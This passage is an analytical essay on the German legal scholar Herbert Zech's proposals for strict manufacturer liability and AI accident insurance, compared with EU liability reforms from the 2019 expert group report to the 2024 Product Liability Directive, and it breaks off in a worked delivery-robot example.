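# Herbert Zech and the reform of EU liability law for artificial intelligence

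## Zech's proposals and their documented links to the EU reforms

The German legal scholar Herbert Zech holds the chair of civil law, technology law and IT law at Humboldt University Berlin and also works at the Weizenbaum Institute, a Berlin research centre for the networked society. Since 2016 he has argued for liability without fault for certain autonomous digital systems, and for considering, in the long run, replacing liability entirely with accident insurance.

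The EU worked on AI liability over the same years as Zech. An expert group set up by the European Commission reported in 2019, the European Parliament drafted a regulation in 2020, and the Commission proposed two directives in 2022. The product liability directive became law in 2024. In 2025 the Commission withdrew the other, which covered fault-based claims involving AI. Zech's proposals and the EU texts overlap in many places, but this is weak evidence that he influenced them, because other scholars were making many of the same proposals, some before he did.

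### Three kinds of liability

Liability law decides who pays for damage. The debate about AI mostly concerns claims that need no contract between the victim and the person who pays. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), which accompanied the proposal that was later withdrawn, describes three routes to compensation and illustrates all of them with a road accident.

Fault-based liability, or negligence liability, falls on someone who caused harm by breaching a duty of care. An example is a driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message. The cyclist normally has to prove the damage, the driver's fault and the causal link between them.

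Strict liability (in German *Gefährdungshaftung*) covers harm from a risky activity or thing, whether or not anyone breached a duty. In Germany, the keeper of a car owes compensation when its operation injures a pedestrian, even if the driver did nothing wrong. From the nineteenth century on, European legislators wrote such rules for railways, motor vehicles, power lines and nuclear plants.

Product liability is a manufacturer's liability for harm caused by a defective product. If a new car's brakes fail because of a manufacturing defect, an injured person can claim against the carmaker. They must prove the defect and that it caused their injury, but not that the carmaker was careless. The EU harmonised product liability law in 1985.

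In *Liability for AI*, an article in the legal journal *ERA Forum*, Zech (2021) argues that product liability is not really strict, although many lawyers call it that because the victim need not prove fault. In his view, finding a product defective implies that its producer fell short of the proper standard, so product liability works in practice like negligence liability. The 1985 directive also allowed a defence for development risks, meaning dangers that nobody could have discovered given the state of science and technology when the product came onto the market. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies' *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019) recommends "strict liability of the producer" for defects, whereas the strict manufacturer liability that Zech proposes does not require a defect.

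### New risks and a shift of control

Zech wrote the 2020 paper *Haftung für künstliche Intelligenz* ("Liability for Artificial Intelligence") for the Bitburg talks, a German conference series on legal policy. He begins with three technological developments that make digital systems more useful and sometimes more dangerous than they were a decade earlier.

The first is learning ability, which lets a system change its behaviour in response to data from the outside world. Because it learns, its programmers no longer have to think through every state it may enter, but they also have less influence over what it does. The second is robotics, which Zech defines as coupling a digital system to physical sensors and actuators. Older software mostly gave information to a person, who then acted on it, whereas a robot can injure someone or damage property without anyone acting in between. The third is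 connectivity, meaning that devices exchange data directly. Zech expected fully automated cars to calculate their movements from data sent by many other vehicles, perhaps through a platform, so that an error far away could cause a collision. Attackers can also use these connections to break into devices.

These developments create new ways of causing harm and change who can prevent familiar kinds of harm. Automation moves control from the user to the manufacturer. For example, the driver of a car becomes a passenger. Learning then moves part of that control from the programmer to whoever trains the system, which may be the manufacturer, a separate company or a business that buys and operates it. In the Bitburg paper, Zech divided the people involved into a manufacturer side and a user side. By 2021 Zech had added a third group, the suppliers who collect and aggregate training data, because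 a market for such data brings in people who influence a system without building or using it.

From this he derives the principle that liability should follow control of risk. To have control in his sense, a person must contribute causally to the risk, know something about it, and be able to change the relevant conduct, either by taking more care or by engaging in the activity less. Someone without such control cannot respond to the threat of liability, so holding them liable does not reduce harm. Liability also fails to reduce harm if nobody can identify the person who has control.

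Zech's argument depends largely on who understands the risks. While a technology is still developing, manufacturers and professional operators usually know more about its dangers than legislators, judges or potential victims. He wants the law to use that knowledge. The same reasoning leads him not to place the same liability on consumers, who buy a system without any special understanding of its risks.

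Zech admits that some existing liability is not based on control. The strict liability of German car keepers, combined with compulsory insurance, mainly spreads the cost of accidents over all keepers and does less to prevent them. He accepts spreading the cost as a justification in its own right, but doubts that it would apply to digital systems, partly because there may be so many of them and partly because insured owners might pay for damage that distant data suppliers caused.

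The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies reasoned similarly. In one of its examples, a private owner decides when and where an autonomous car drives, while the producer handles maintenance and supplies the algorithms that choose the route and speed. The group concluded that it may therefore be much more appropriate to hold the producer liable than the owner. It listed more technical features than Zech did: complexity, opacity, openness, autonomy, limited predictability, dependence on data and vulnerability to attack. The list includes learning and connectivity under other names. It has no separate entry for robotics, although the group's main candidates for strict liability were machines that move in public spaces.

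Zech noted the convergence himself in a 2021 footnote, writing that a Commission report of February 2020 "now explicitly addresses" connectivity and openness, autonomy and data dependency, but he did not claim credit for it. The same footnote begins by citing Gerald Spindler, another German law professor, who had discussed such features in 2019 and was a member of the expert group.

### Tools, not legal persons

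When a machine acts in ways that nobody programmed in detail, the question arises whether the machine itself should be liable. Lawyers have discussed legal personality for software since the last century. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a specific legal status for robots, possibly "electronic personality". The suggestion was highly controversial, and opponents sent an open letter to the Commission in 2018.

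For Zech, the rest of liability law depends on whether digital systems are treated as tools or as actors, and he chooses tools. He argues that although these systems are becoming more complex and powerful, the law can still assess and shape how people use them, so it can continue to treat them as tools. It follows that some person or company is always responsible for the system, and the law has to determine which one.

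The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies reached the same conclusion and gave more reasons for it. The experts held that harm from even fully autonomous technology generally comes down to risks attributable to existing natural or legal persons, and that where it does not, new laws directed at individuals are a better response than a new category of person. They then considered what electronic personality would achieve in practice. A judgment against a person without assets is worthless, so if the law made an autonomous car liable for its own accidents, somebody would have to give the car money or pay its insurance premiums. If the money ran out, victims would have a strong incentive to pursue the person who benefits from the car, much as creditors try to reach the owners behind an empty company. If the money always sufficed, victims would be no better off than under ordinary liability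 and insurance, and the car's personality would be a formality. The experts confined this conclusion to liability and took no position on whether, for instance, an AI might one day sit on a company board.

The group borrowed one idea from the law of persons. An employer is often liable for an employee's mistakes, and the group wanted the same to hold for a business that replaces the employee with an autonomous system. A hospital, for example, should not escape liability for a failed operation just because a robot performed it. The robot would be comparable to a helper for the purpose of the hospital's liability, but only the hospital would pay.

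Nothing links the experts' position to Zech. On this point they cited, among others, the German law professor Gerhard Wagner and three members of their own group, Ryan Abbott, Ugo Pagallo and Bernhard Koch.

### The three-step timetable

The Bitburg paper ends with recommendations for the short, medium and long term, without giving years. Zech worded each more cautiously than the last. He wrote that the courts "can" react in the short term, that legislators should consider the medium-term recommendation, and that the long-term one is something to discuss.

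In the short term, Zech would rely on the courts to adapt existing law to learning and connected systems. Under fault-based liability, judges largely decide how much care a manufacturer or user must take, and they can adjust these duties and the rules on proof without waiting for a new statute. Product liability also plays a large part at this stage. But Zech cautions that judges know less about a new technology than its developers do, and that they assess an accident with hindsight. If they set the duties of care very high, fault-based liability approaches strict liability without any decision by parliament, and companies face uncertainty until the case law settles. Judges also cannot impose a duty to avoid a danger that nobody could have known about.

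Because of these gaps, Zech proposes strict liability in the medium term for certain digital systems that the legislature clearly defines. Writing such a law first requires sorting systems by risk. Zech connects this task with the "criticality pyramid" of the German Data Ethics Commission, which advised the federal government and in 2019 proposed graded rules for algorithmic systems. He also calls for clear conditions and maximum amounts for liability, so that companies can calculate and insure their exposure.

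Strict liability still requires the victim to show who or what caused the damage. This may become impossible when many systems are connected, so Zech raises the long-term possibility of an "AI accident insurance" modelled on Germany's statutory insurance for accidents at work. It would pay once it was clear that a system of a covered type had caused the harm, without anyone having to identify the person responsible. He ties the idea to a future in which people can no longer avoid digital systems.

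In 2022 the European Commission compared three options: easing the burden of proof for victims of AI; easing it and adding strict liability for AI uses with a specific risk profile, possibly with mandatory insurance; or easing it first and reviewing the other measures later. The third option, which the Commission called a "staged approach", loosely resembles Zech's first two steps. However, Zech assigned the first step to the courts, while the Commission wanted legislation, and the insurance in the Commission's options would accompany liability rather than replace it. Legislators facing an immature technology also tend to begin with the milder measure, regardless of who advises them.

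### Chronology

Publication dates limit which texts could have influenced others. Zech's first contribution, a 2016 chapter in *Intelligente Agenten und das Recht* ("Intelligent Agents and the Law"), already discussed strict liability for manufacturers, liability on the user side and an insurance solution. The EU expert group's report was published on 21 November 2019, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. The European Commission's planning document *Adapting liability rules to the digital age and circular economy* (2021) split the work between two departments, with one unit responsible for product liability and another for AI. In *The European Parliament proposal for a regulation on liability* (2022), Zech found that the Parliament's draft had left the responsibility of manufacturers unsettled.

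| Date | Zech | EU institutions |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Chapter in *Intelligente Agenten und das Recht* | |
| February 2017 | | Parliament's resolution on robotics |
| March 2018 | | Commission sets up the expert group, which meets from June 2018 to May 2019 |
| 2019 | Chapter in the first Münster volume on AI liability | Expert group report (21 November) |
| 2020 | Bitburg paper; opinion for the Juristentag, the German lawyers' congress | Commission's White Paper on AI and liability report (19 February); Parliament's draft regulation (20 October) |
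| January 2021 | Article in *ERA Forum* | |
| 2022 | Article on the Parliament's draft (4 November); supplement to the Juristentag opinion on the same draft | Commission proposes the AI Liability Directive and a new Product Liability Directive (28 September) |
| 2023 | Chapter in the second Münster volume | |
| 2024 | | New Product Liability Directive |
| 2025 | | Commission withdraws the AI Liability Directive |

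The expert group held its last meeting in May 2019. Of the works in the table, its members could have read only the 2016 chapter and the first Münster chapter in time. The Juristentag opinion, Zech's most detailed treatment, came too late. His 2022 article appeared five weeks after the Commission published its proposals, and the 2023 chapter could at most have influenced the later negotiations on product liability.

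### What the documents show

A sixteen-member formation of the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies wrote the 2019 report. Zech was not a member, and the report's footnotes do not name him. Two members, Georg Borges and Gerald Spindler, appear on the published list under Germany alone, and a third, Christiane Wendehorst, under Austria and Germany.

Zech may have influenced the experts without being cited, but they may simply have taken the ideas they shared with him from colleagues such as Spindler and Borges. In the Bitburg paper, Zech lists writers who had proposed strict liability for manufacturers, including Spindler, and also cites his own 2016 chapter. A longer list of supporters of strict liability for users or operators begins with a book from 2001, and a footnote on insurance refers to Borges.

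The best evidence of contact is two conference volumes from Münster, each with a chapter by Zech. The first, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and the Internet of Things* (2019), was edited by Sebastian Lohsse, Reiner Schulze and the European Commission official Dirk Staudenmayer. Zech's chapter covers the specific risks of modern IT. The other contributors included Borges, Spindler, Koch and Ernst Karner, all members of the expert group. The group knew the book, because its report cites Koch's chapter on product liability when discussing legal personality. Several of the experts, and at least one Commission official, therefore probably had access to Zech's chapter before the report appeared. Nothing in the report's footnotes indicates that any of them took a rule from it.

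The second volume followed in 2023 and responded to proposals the Commission had already published in September 2022. According to *Liability for AI*, a page about the book from Zech's chair at Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin, it grew out of a colloquium that was the first expert event on those proposals. Borges, Spindler, Koch and Wendehorst contributed again, and Zech wrote about problems of complexity in the part on causation, fault and proof.

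Other scholars' links to the reforms are much better documented. In its impact assessment, the European Commission relied repeatedly on a comparative study of liability law that it had commissioned from Karner, Koch and the American law professor Mark Geistfeld. The European Law Institute, an independent association of lawyers, also took part in the Commission's public consultation on civil liability. Koch, Borghetti and colleagues set out its views in *ELI Response to Public Consultation on Civil Liability*. Zech was not among the seven authors, four of whom had belonged to the expert group.

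Zech's own footnotes indicate that he drew on the EU texts. In the *ERA Forum* article, he took up the distinction between a frontend operator, who decides on the use of a system, and a backend operator, who continuously defines its features and supports it. He credited the distinction to the expert group and added that the Parliament had adopted it in October 2020. He was commenting on an idea that had already passed from one EU document to another. He objected that the Parliament's definition of an operator might let manufacturers, who have the most control, escape strict liability.

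## Strict liability for high-risk AI, and whether operators or manufacturers should bear it

In the medium term, Zech proposes strict liability for certain digital systems, based on an economic argument about incentives. He regards liability law as an indirect way of controlling risk. Its aim is to bring risk to the level at which a technology's benefits outweigh its harm by the widest margin, rather than to prevent every accident.

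### How strict liability changes a firm's decisions

Under fault-based liability, a company pays for an accident only if it took less care than the law requires. This gives it a reason to take the required care, but no reason to do more. It also has no reason to run fewer machines, because it owes nothing for accidents that happen despite due care. Under strict liability, the company pays for those accidents too, so it has to decide both how carefully to act and how much of the activity is worth undertaking, which economists call the activity level.

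In a hypothetical example, a firm's fleet of delivery robots earns 80,000 euros a year before accident costs. Although the firm takes due care, the robots cause an average of 100,000 euros of harm to passers-by each year.

| | Fault-based liability | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Firm pays victims | 0 | 100,000 euros |
| Victims bear themselves | 100,000 euros | 0 |
| Firm's annual result | 80,000 euros profit | 20,000 euros loss |
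| Firm's likely decision | Keep the fleet running | Withdraw, reduce or improve the fleet |

Under fault-based liability the fleet stays on the streets, although it does 20,000 euros more harm each year than it earns. Now suppose the firm's engineers know of a software change that would cost 10,000 euros a year and halve the harm. Under fault-based liability, the firm has a financial reason to make the change only if a court would know about it and treat it as part of due care. Under strict liability the change pays for itself whatever a court knows. The firm spends 10,000 euros on the software and pays 50,000 in compensation for the remaining harm, which leaves a yearly profit of 20,000.

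Zech considers strict liability suitable for new technologies because it uses private knowledge in this way. Under fault-based liability, judges weigh the benefits and risks of the conduct when they set the duty of care, whereas strict liability leaves that judgment to the better-informed company. Zech takes the point from Gerhard Wagner, who described strict liability in 1999 as a way of using private information about risk. The company that pays must also be able to improve the technology, or at least have a contract, such as a patent licence, through which it can put pressure on someone who can.

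Fault-based liability gives potential victims a reason to protect themselves, because they may have to bear their own losses. Strict liability weakens this incentive. But a pedestrian cannot guard against a danger she has never heard of, or avoid machines that are everywhere. In such cases, Zech argues, fault-based liability promotes new technology at the expense of the people it injures, as it did in early industrialisation. He considers this unjust, and unwise because the public may turn against the technology.

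Liability deters a firm less if it cannot pay. A company with assets of 30,000 euros has little to fear from a claim for 100,000 euros in damages. Zech therefore wants lawmakers to require liability insurance or other financial security, to prevent thinly capitalised companies from running risky systems.

### Deterrence and unknown risks

Zech thinks the most important objection to strict liability is that it may deter companies from useful innovation by exposing them to large claims. He replies that strict liability prohibits nothing and only requires each company to judge for itself whether a technology is worth using. A regulator who knows too little about a danger might have to ban the technology as a precaution, so liability leaves companies more freedom. Zech borrows the law professor Indra Spiecker genannt Döhmann's description of liability as a "freedom-emphasising uncertainty rule".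 The clear conditions and maximum amounts he calls for are also meant to prevent unnecessary deterrence.

This reply works best when a ban is the realistic alternative. For most AI systems the alternative is the existing fault-based liability, which is a lighter burden than strict liability. The robot example also shows how strict liability could stop a useful activity. If the fleet saved its customers a further 30,000 euros that the firm could not charge for, its total benefit would be 110,000 euros, more than the harm it causes, but the firm would still lose money and stop operating it. Zech comes close to addressing this problem at the end of his *ERA Forum* article, where he writes that inventors should bear the risks of a technology in parallel with capturing its benefits through patents. However, patents capture only some of those benefits.

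The other objection concerns unknown risks. Hans-Bernd Schäfer and Claus Ott argue in their textbook on the economic analysis of civil law that liability for a danger cannot influence what a company does if the company cannot recognise the danger. Zech answers that ignorance is a matter of degree. A developer of a novel technology can at least recognise that it may create new risks, and can be expected to weigh that possibility before going ahead. He also expects liability to encourage research into poorly understood dangers.

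His answer shows that some incentive remains, but an imprecise one. A company that knows only that something might go wrong cannot enter the 100,000 euros from the example in its accounts, and it may be too cautious or not cautious enough. Insurers have the same difficulty. In 2020 the European Parliament acknowledged that a lack of claims data made it hard to develop insurance for new technologies.

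### Zech's order of liable parties

Zech would place strict liability for high-risk systems on manufacturers first, because he wants whoever has control to be liable. He cites two works by Wagner and his own opinion for the Juristentag in support.

Operators come next, but only those with special expertise, whom Zech defines as businesses whose main purpose is running digital systems. A company with a fleet of automated vehicles would qualify. A supermarket with a cleaning robot presumably would not. Consumers, who lack such expertise, would never be strictly liable as operators.

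A practical drawback of this order is that someone hit by the supermarket's robot would have to claim against the robot's manufacturer, which might be abroad, or prove that the supermarket was at fault. The European Parliament said it concentrated on operators partly because the operator will often be the first person the victim can identify.

### The expert group's findings

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies addressed the same choice in findings 9 to 12 of its 2019 report. According to finding 9, strict liability is appropriate if, for example, a technology operates in non-private environments and may typically cause significant harm. The group had in mind vehicles, drones and delivery or cleaning robots above a certain weight and speed. It did not recommend strict liability for most smart home appliances. It also doubted that strict liability suited surgical or industrial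 robots that stay in one place, where contracts or workers' compensation already protect the few people exposed.

In one of the group's examples, a sensor malfunction causes a robot carrying heavy parts to leave a factory and run into a passer-by. The experts thought the passer-by should be able to claim compensation from the factory without proving carelessness, even if the rules for motor vehicles did not apply.

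The experts wrote that novelty alone does not justify strict liability. They wanted it where a danger is comparable to one already subject to strict liability, because people harmed by similar dangers should receive similar treatment. Zech also limits strict liability to high-risk systems, but he thinks novelty strengthens the case for it, because companies' knowledge is furthest ahead of the courts' when a technology is new.

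Finding 10 places strict liability on the operator, meaning the person who controls the risk of the operation and benefits from it. The experts had debated at length whether to choose the producer instead. Producers can often prevent accidents at the lowest cost, and as cars become more autonomous, technical failures will cause more of the accidents. But owners decide when and where to use a machine, and they would pay for the producer's insurance anyway through the machine's price. The experts chose the term "operator" because it is more flexible than "owner", "user" or "keeper".

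Under finding 11, if there is more than one operator, the one with more control is liable. The group introduced the distinction between frontend and backend operators here, and Zech later took it up. The experts recommended that legislators decide in advance which operator is liable. For highly automated cars, for example, the law could designate the provider that runs the system and enters the car in the national register. In finding 12, the group adds that some existing defences no longer fit. A rule that depends on what the driver could have avoided makes little sense when the driver is effectively a passenger.

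Under the experts' scheme, a manufacturer that keeps updating and steering its products can be a backend operator. The experts may then reach the same result as Zech, but they base liability on control over the operation. A manufacturer that sells a machine and has no further part in running it would be strictly liable under Zech's proposal, but not under the experts' rules for operators.

### The operator in Parliament's draft

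The draft regulation annexed to the European Parliament's resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) also concentrates on operators. Parliament adopted the resolution by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. Parliament could not enact the draft itself and could only ask the Commission to propose such a law.

Under Article 4, the operator of a high-risk AI system is strictly liable for the harm it causes. The operator cannot escape liability by proving due diligence or by arguing that the system acted autonomously. Only *force majeure*, an overwhelming outside event, releases the operator. "High risk" means a significant potential to cause harm at random and beyond what people can reasonably expect. The draft gives the example of people on a public square, in contrast to a hospital patient, who has usually consented to the use of the system.

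An annex was to list all high-risk systems, and the Commission was to review it at least every six months. Parliament left the annex blank. A complete list would meet Zech's demand for clear conditions, but it would not cover a dangerous new system until the Commission had classified it. In the resolution, Parliament asked for strict liability for unlisted systems that had repeatedly caused serious harm, but the draft's articles contain no such rule.

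Article 5 limits compensation to two million euros for death or injury and one million for damage to property or for significant immaterial harm that leads to a provable economic loss. If several people suffer harm from the same operation of a system, they share the maximum. For example, if five people each have injuries worth one million euros, each receives 400,000. The draft justifies the low ceiling on the ground that it concerns harm to a single person, which fits poorly with this sharing rule. Zech also supports maximum amounts, but victims bear any harm above the ceiling and the operator need not take it into account, which weakens the incentive he wants strict liability to create.

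For all other AI systems, Article 8 provides for fault-based liability with a presumption of fault. The operator avoids liability by proving, for instance, that it chose a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed all available updates. If a hacker caused the harm and cannot be found or cannot pay, the operator remains liable.

| | Zech | Expert group | Parliament's draft |
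|---|---|---|---|
| Systems under strict liability | Clearly defined high-risk systems | Mainly machines in public spaces that may cause significant harm | Systems listed in an annex |
| Who is liable | Manufacturers, then specialised operators | The operator with more control | All operators jointly, with an exception for some backend operators |
| Consumers | Never liable as operators | Can be liable as frontend operators | Can be liable as frontend operators |
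| Maximum amounts | Yes | Should follow the rules for comparable risks | Two million and one million euros |

Parliament drew on the expert group's report. The resolution lists the report among its sources, and recital 10 of the draft repeats, almost word for word, the experts' observation that continuous updates matter more as systems become more autonomous. Zech is not among the listed sources. Wendehorst (2022), in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, also saw a "striking resemblance" between the draft and policy considerations within parts of the Commission.

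### Zech's criticism of Article 3(d)

Article 3(d) counts both frontend and backend operators as operators, but excludes a backend operator whose liability is "already covered" by the 1985 Product Liability Directive. Zech points out that this could exclude every backend operator within the scope of the directive, which would include manufacturers, or exclude backend operators only when the directive actually gives the victim compensation for the damage in question.

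For example, a privately owned autonomous car whose software the manufacturer continuously updates might injure a cyclist who cannot prove a defect. On the broad reading, only the owner is strictly liable. On the narrow reading, the manufacturer is still strictly liable as backend operator, because the cyclist has recovered nothing under product liability.

Zech did not choose between the readings, but other parts of the draft favour the broad one. Under recital 10 and Article 11, the Product Liability Directive applies to a backend operator who is also the producer. The regulation takes precedence only if the producer is the frontend operator or the sole operator. A company that builds and runs its own robotaxis would be strictly liable under the regulation, while one that sells the same cars to private owners and maintains their software would not. Zech's criticism is therefore justified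 in the second case, which matters most to him because he would hold the manufacturer strictly liable, and never the private owner.

The 2021 article once describes the exception as applying to *frontend* operators. This must be a slip, because the provision Zech quotes exempts backend operators, and he had just explained that manufacturers might count as backend operators without the exception. The abstract of his 2022 article repeats the criticism in general terms, without mentioning either type of operator.

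Parliament made the exception because it wanted the regulation and a revised Product Liability Directive to form two pillars, and it asked for the revised directive to treat backend operators as producers. Zech instead proposed adding genuinely strict liability for manufacturers of clearly defined high-risk systems to the product liability regime.

### The Commission's choice and the withdrawal

The AI Liability Directive that the Commission proposed in September 2022 would have made fault-based claims easier to prove and left national rules on strict liability as they were. It included neither Parliament's strict liability for operators nor Zech's for manufacturers. Five years after the deadline for member states to implement the directive, the Commission would have reviewed whether operators of certain systems should be liable without fault, so a decision on strict liability was unlikely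 before 2030. The European Commission's *Richtlinie über KI-Haftung* (2022), the German version of the proposal, justifies this staged approach as a way to intervene in national law as little as possible at first.

The German states examined the same question. A report on AI liability published by Justiz NRW, the justice portal of North Rhine-Westphalia, includes a chapter that discusses Parliament's draft and whether liability without fault or defect is necessary. In 2023 the states' justice ministers supported the Commission's preference for fault-based liability.

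Parliament assigned the proposal to Axel Voss, the German member who had also been responsible for the 2020 resolution. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a page that tracks the proposal, the legislators suspended work until they had adopted the AI Act, the EU's safety regulation for AI. In September 2024 Parliament's research service recommended combining fault-based and strict liability, and adopting a wider regulation that covers software in general.

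The Commission announced in its February 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it foresaw no agreement. It would consider whether to make another proposal or take a different approach. Parliament's committees disagreed about the directive. In May the Internal Market and Consumer Protection Committee called it premature and unnecessary and urged the Legal Affairs Committee to propose rejecting it, while Voss was still planning a draft report for June. The withdrawal became official in October 2025.

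Agence Europe's *European Parliament wants to resurrect AI Liability Directive, with some fundamental changes* reports that many members of Parliament had criticised the decision. Its headline refers to a study for the Legal Affairs Committee, not to a vote of Parliament. That study, Bertolini's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), was published in July and called for strict liability for high-risk systems. Bertolini did not want to restore the Commission's text. MLex's *Strict liability for AI damages called for by EU Parliament study* (2025) reports that he considered it worse than no legislation. He would make a single operator responsible to the victim, whereas Parliament's 2020 draft had made several operators jointly liable and Zech had put manufacturers first.

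## Product liability for software and for dangers nobody could foresee

The Product Liability Directive of 2024 makes manufacturers pay, as Zech wants, but only for harm caused by a defect in their product. In his view, requiring a defect reintroduces fault.

### Why proving a defect resembles proving fault

Under Article 6 of the 1985 directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Someone who claims that a product's design is defective therefore usually has to identify a precaution that the manufacturer could reasonably have taken, which is much the same test that a judge applies in a negligence case. This supports the view of Zech and Wagner that product liability is negligence liability in practice. Zech adds that the victim still has to prove the defect, so the directive relieves victims of only part of the burden of proof.

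Under the development risk defence in Article 7(e), a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect when it put the product into circulation. This strengthens the parallel with fault-based liability, which does not cover undiscoverable dangers either.

Zech's comparison of product liability with negligence is largely accurate for design defects, and the way an AI system learns is a matter of design. The comparison does not fit manufacturing defects. If one brake in a hundred thousand leaves the factory with a crack, the carmaker is liable even if its inspections were as good as any in the industry. In a 1995 case about an exploding mineral water bottle, Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to apply the development risk defence to manufacturing defects of this kind. A manufacturer's own ignorance is also not enough for the defence, because the EU's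 Court of Justice held in 1997 that the most advanced accessible knowledge counts.

### Liability without a defect

Under Zech's alternative, the victim of a clearly defined high-risk system would have to prove only that the system caused the harm. The manufacturer could not reply that the system met every reasonable expectation of safety, or that nobody could have known of the danger.

Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van and a delivery robot hits her, although it brakes as quickly as any machine of its weight can. The robot may well have no defect, in which case the child would get no compensation under product liability, but under Zech's proposal the manufacturer would have to pay.

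The change would also make trials simpler. To prove a design defect in a learning system, a victim may need experts to explain what a different training method would have done. Without the defect requirement, victims would not need that evidence, but the parties may instead dispute whether the robot belongs to a category that the legislature has defined as high-risk. Someone injured by a system just outside the definition would still have to prove a defect.

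### The expert group's findings and Parliament's paragraph 8

In 2019, the Commission's expert group kept the defect requirement but proposed removing much of what Zech criticises. Under finding 13 of its report, product liability should cover products and components in digital as well as tangible form. Under finding 14, manufacturers should be liable even for defects that appear after sale, as long as they still control updates or upgrades, and should have no development risk defence. Under finding 15, the manufacturer should have to prove that there was no defect if a technology has demonstrably caused harm but it would be disproportionately difficult or expensive to establish how safe it should have been or that it fell short.

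The experts thought a manufacturer should be liable even for an unforeseeable defect if it could predict that unforeseen developments might occur. This resembles Zech's answer to the objection about unknown risks, but the resemblance is weak evidence of his influence, because criticism of the development risk defence is as old as the 1985 directive. Article 15 of that directive allowed member states to abolish the defence.

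Even if all three findings were law, the child hit by the well-built robot would have no claim against the manufacturer in its role as manufacturer. She would instead have a claim against the operator under the experts' separate rule on strict liability for machines in public spaces.

Parliament was more cautious. In paragraph 8 of its October 2020 resolution, it asked the Commission to clarify whether digital content and digital services count as products, and to consider adapting the concepts of damage, defect and producer. It wanted "producer" to include developers, programmers, service providers and backend operators. It also asked the Commission to consider reversing the burden of proof in clearly defined cases. The paragraph contains no request to abolish the development risk defence.

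### The Juristentag of September 2022

Zech had written his opinion for the Juristentag in 2020, but the organisers postponed the congress because of the pandemic. It met in Bonn from 21 to 23 September 2022, with about 1,500 participants. Its civil law section, chaired by Wagner, discussed whether and how liability law should develop in response to autonomous digital technology.

Koster (2022) reported in the law journal *Betriebs-Berater* that the section asked the EU to state in Article 2 of the Product Liability Directive that the directive covers software, and to extend liability for digital products to development risks. It also asked the German courts to develop the fault-based liability of manufacturers under section 823 of the Civil Code. Once an autonomous digital system has caused harm, courts should presume that it was defective and that the manufacturer breached its duty. Once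 the defect is established, they should also presume that the defect caused the victim's injury. The manufacturer could rebut both presumptions.

Wagner called the resolutions astonishingly progressive by the standards of the Juristentag. Koster lists no recommendation of strict liability without a defect, so it is unclear whether the section voted on Zech's proposal. The measures she does list would have brought German law closer to his proposal, because a manufacturer that cannot explain why its system caused an accident would find it hard to prove that the system had no defect. But a manufacturer with good records could still win. In the case of the child and the van, it might use the robot's data to show that no safer design would have stopped in time.

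The Commission published its proposals five days after the congress ended, so the resolutions came too late to shape them. The resolutions could still have reached the directive's negotiators over the following two years. The negotiators did not need the advice on software, which the Commission's proposal already covered, and they did not follow the advice on development risks.

### What the 2024 directive changed

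The EU (2024) expressly lists software as a product in Article 4(1) of the new directive. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German government's bill to transpose the directive, explains that this applies whether a program runs on a device or in the cloud. The developer of an AI system is therefore a manufacturer. Article 2(2) of the directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product remains liable for that product.

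Article 7(2)(c) now explicitly requires courts to consider the effects of a product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale when they decide whether it is defective. According to recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but cannot override them.

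The directive also extends the period for which a manufacturer is responsible. Under the 1985 directive, the decisive moment was when the manufacturer put the product into circulation. Under Article 7(2)(e) of the new directive, if the manufacturer keeps control of the product after that, courts judge it by the safety people could expect when that control ended. A manufacturer has control, as Article 4(5) defines it, while it supplies updates, allows someone else to supply them, or is merely able to supply them itself.

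Article 11(2) adds that a manufacturer with such control cannot escape liability by showing that a defect arose after sale, if the cause was software, a connected digital service, a substantial modification or the lack of an update needed for safety. The directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates, but a manufacturer that could have provided a necessary one may be liable for the resulting damage. These rules closely follow the expert group's finding 14. They also fit Zech's principle that liability should follow control, though they cover only defective products.

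The directive also covers some of the other parties who may have control in Zech's sense. The German government gives the example of an autonomous car that crashes because its navigation service suddenly stops sending traffic data. If the carmaker agreed to the connection and the failure makes the car defective, both the carmaker and the service provider are liable. It is less clear whether a company that only sold training data would be liable.

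Under Article 8(2), a company that substantially modifies a product without the manufacturer's consent, and then markets it or puts it into service, becomes its manufacturer. An AI system's continuous learning can amount to such a modification. A courier company that retrains its robots on its own initiative might therefore be liable as their manufacturer.

The legislators kept the old rule on development risks with one change. Article 11(1)(e) still frees the manufacturer from liability if the objective state of science and technology did not allow anyone to discover the defect. But if the manufacturer keeps control of the product, the knowledge available during that period counts too. The German government concludes that such manufacturers must follow scientific developments and, where necessary, correct defects that become discoverable later.

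Article 18 lets member states depart from the defence by keeping existing rules that make manufacturers liable for development risks. They may also introduce new ones, but only for specific categories of products, and only if the rules serve a public interest and are proportionate. The Commission's 2022 proposal had not included this option.

The new directive is in one respect more generous than Zech's proposal, which includes maximum amounts of liability. The new directive abolishes the overall limit that the 1985 directive let member states set on a manufacturer's liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect.

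### A delivery robot with an unforeseeable fault

Suppose a manufacturer sells a delivery robot to a courier company and can still update its software. The robot keeps learning from its journeys. After a year, an unusual combination of reflections from wet pavements and shop windows has led it to mistake certain pedestrians for empty space. It runs into a woman and breaks her leg. No engineer or scientist could have predicted this particular error.

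Under the 1985 directive, the woman will probably receive nothing. She has to show that the robot was defective when the manufacturer put it into circulation. If she relies on the learned error itself, the manufacturer can answer under Article 7(b) that this defect probably did not exist then. If she relies on the design that allowed the robot to learn the error, the defect did exist then, but the manufacturer can answer under Article 7(e) that nobody could have discovered it.

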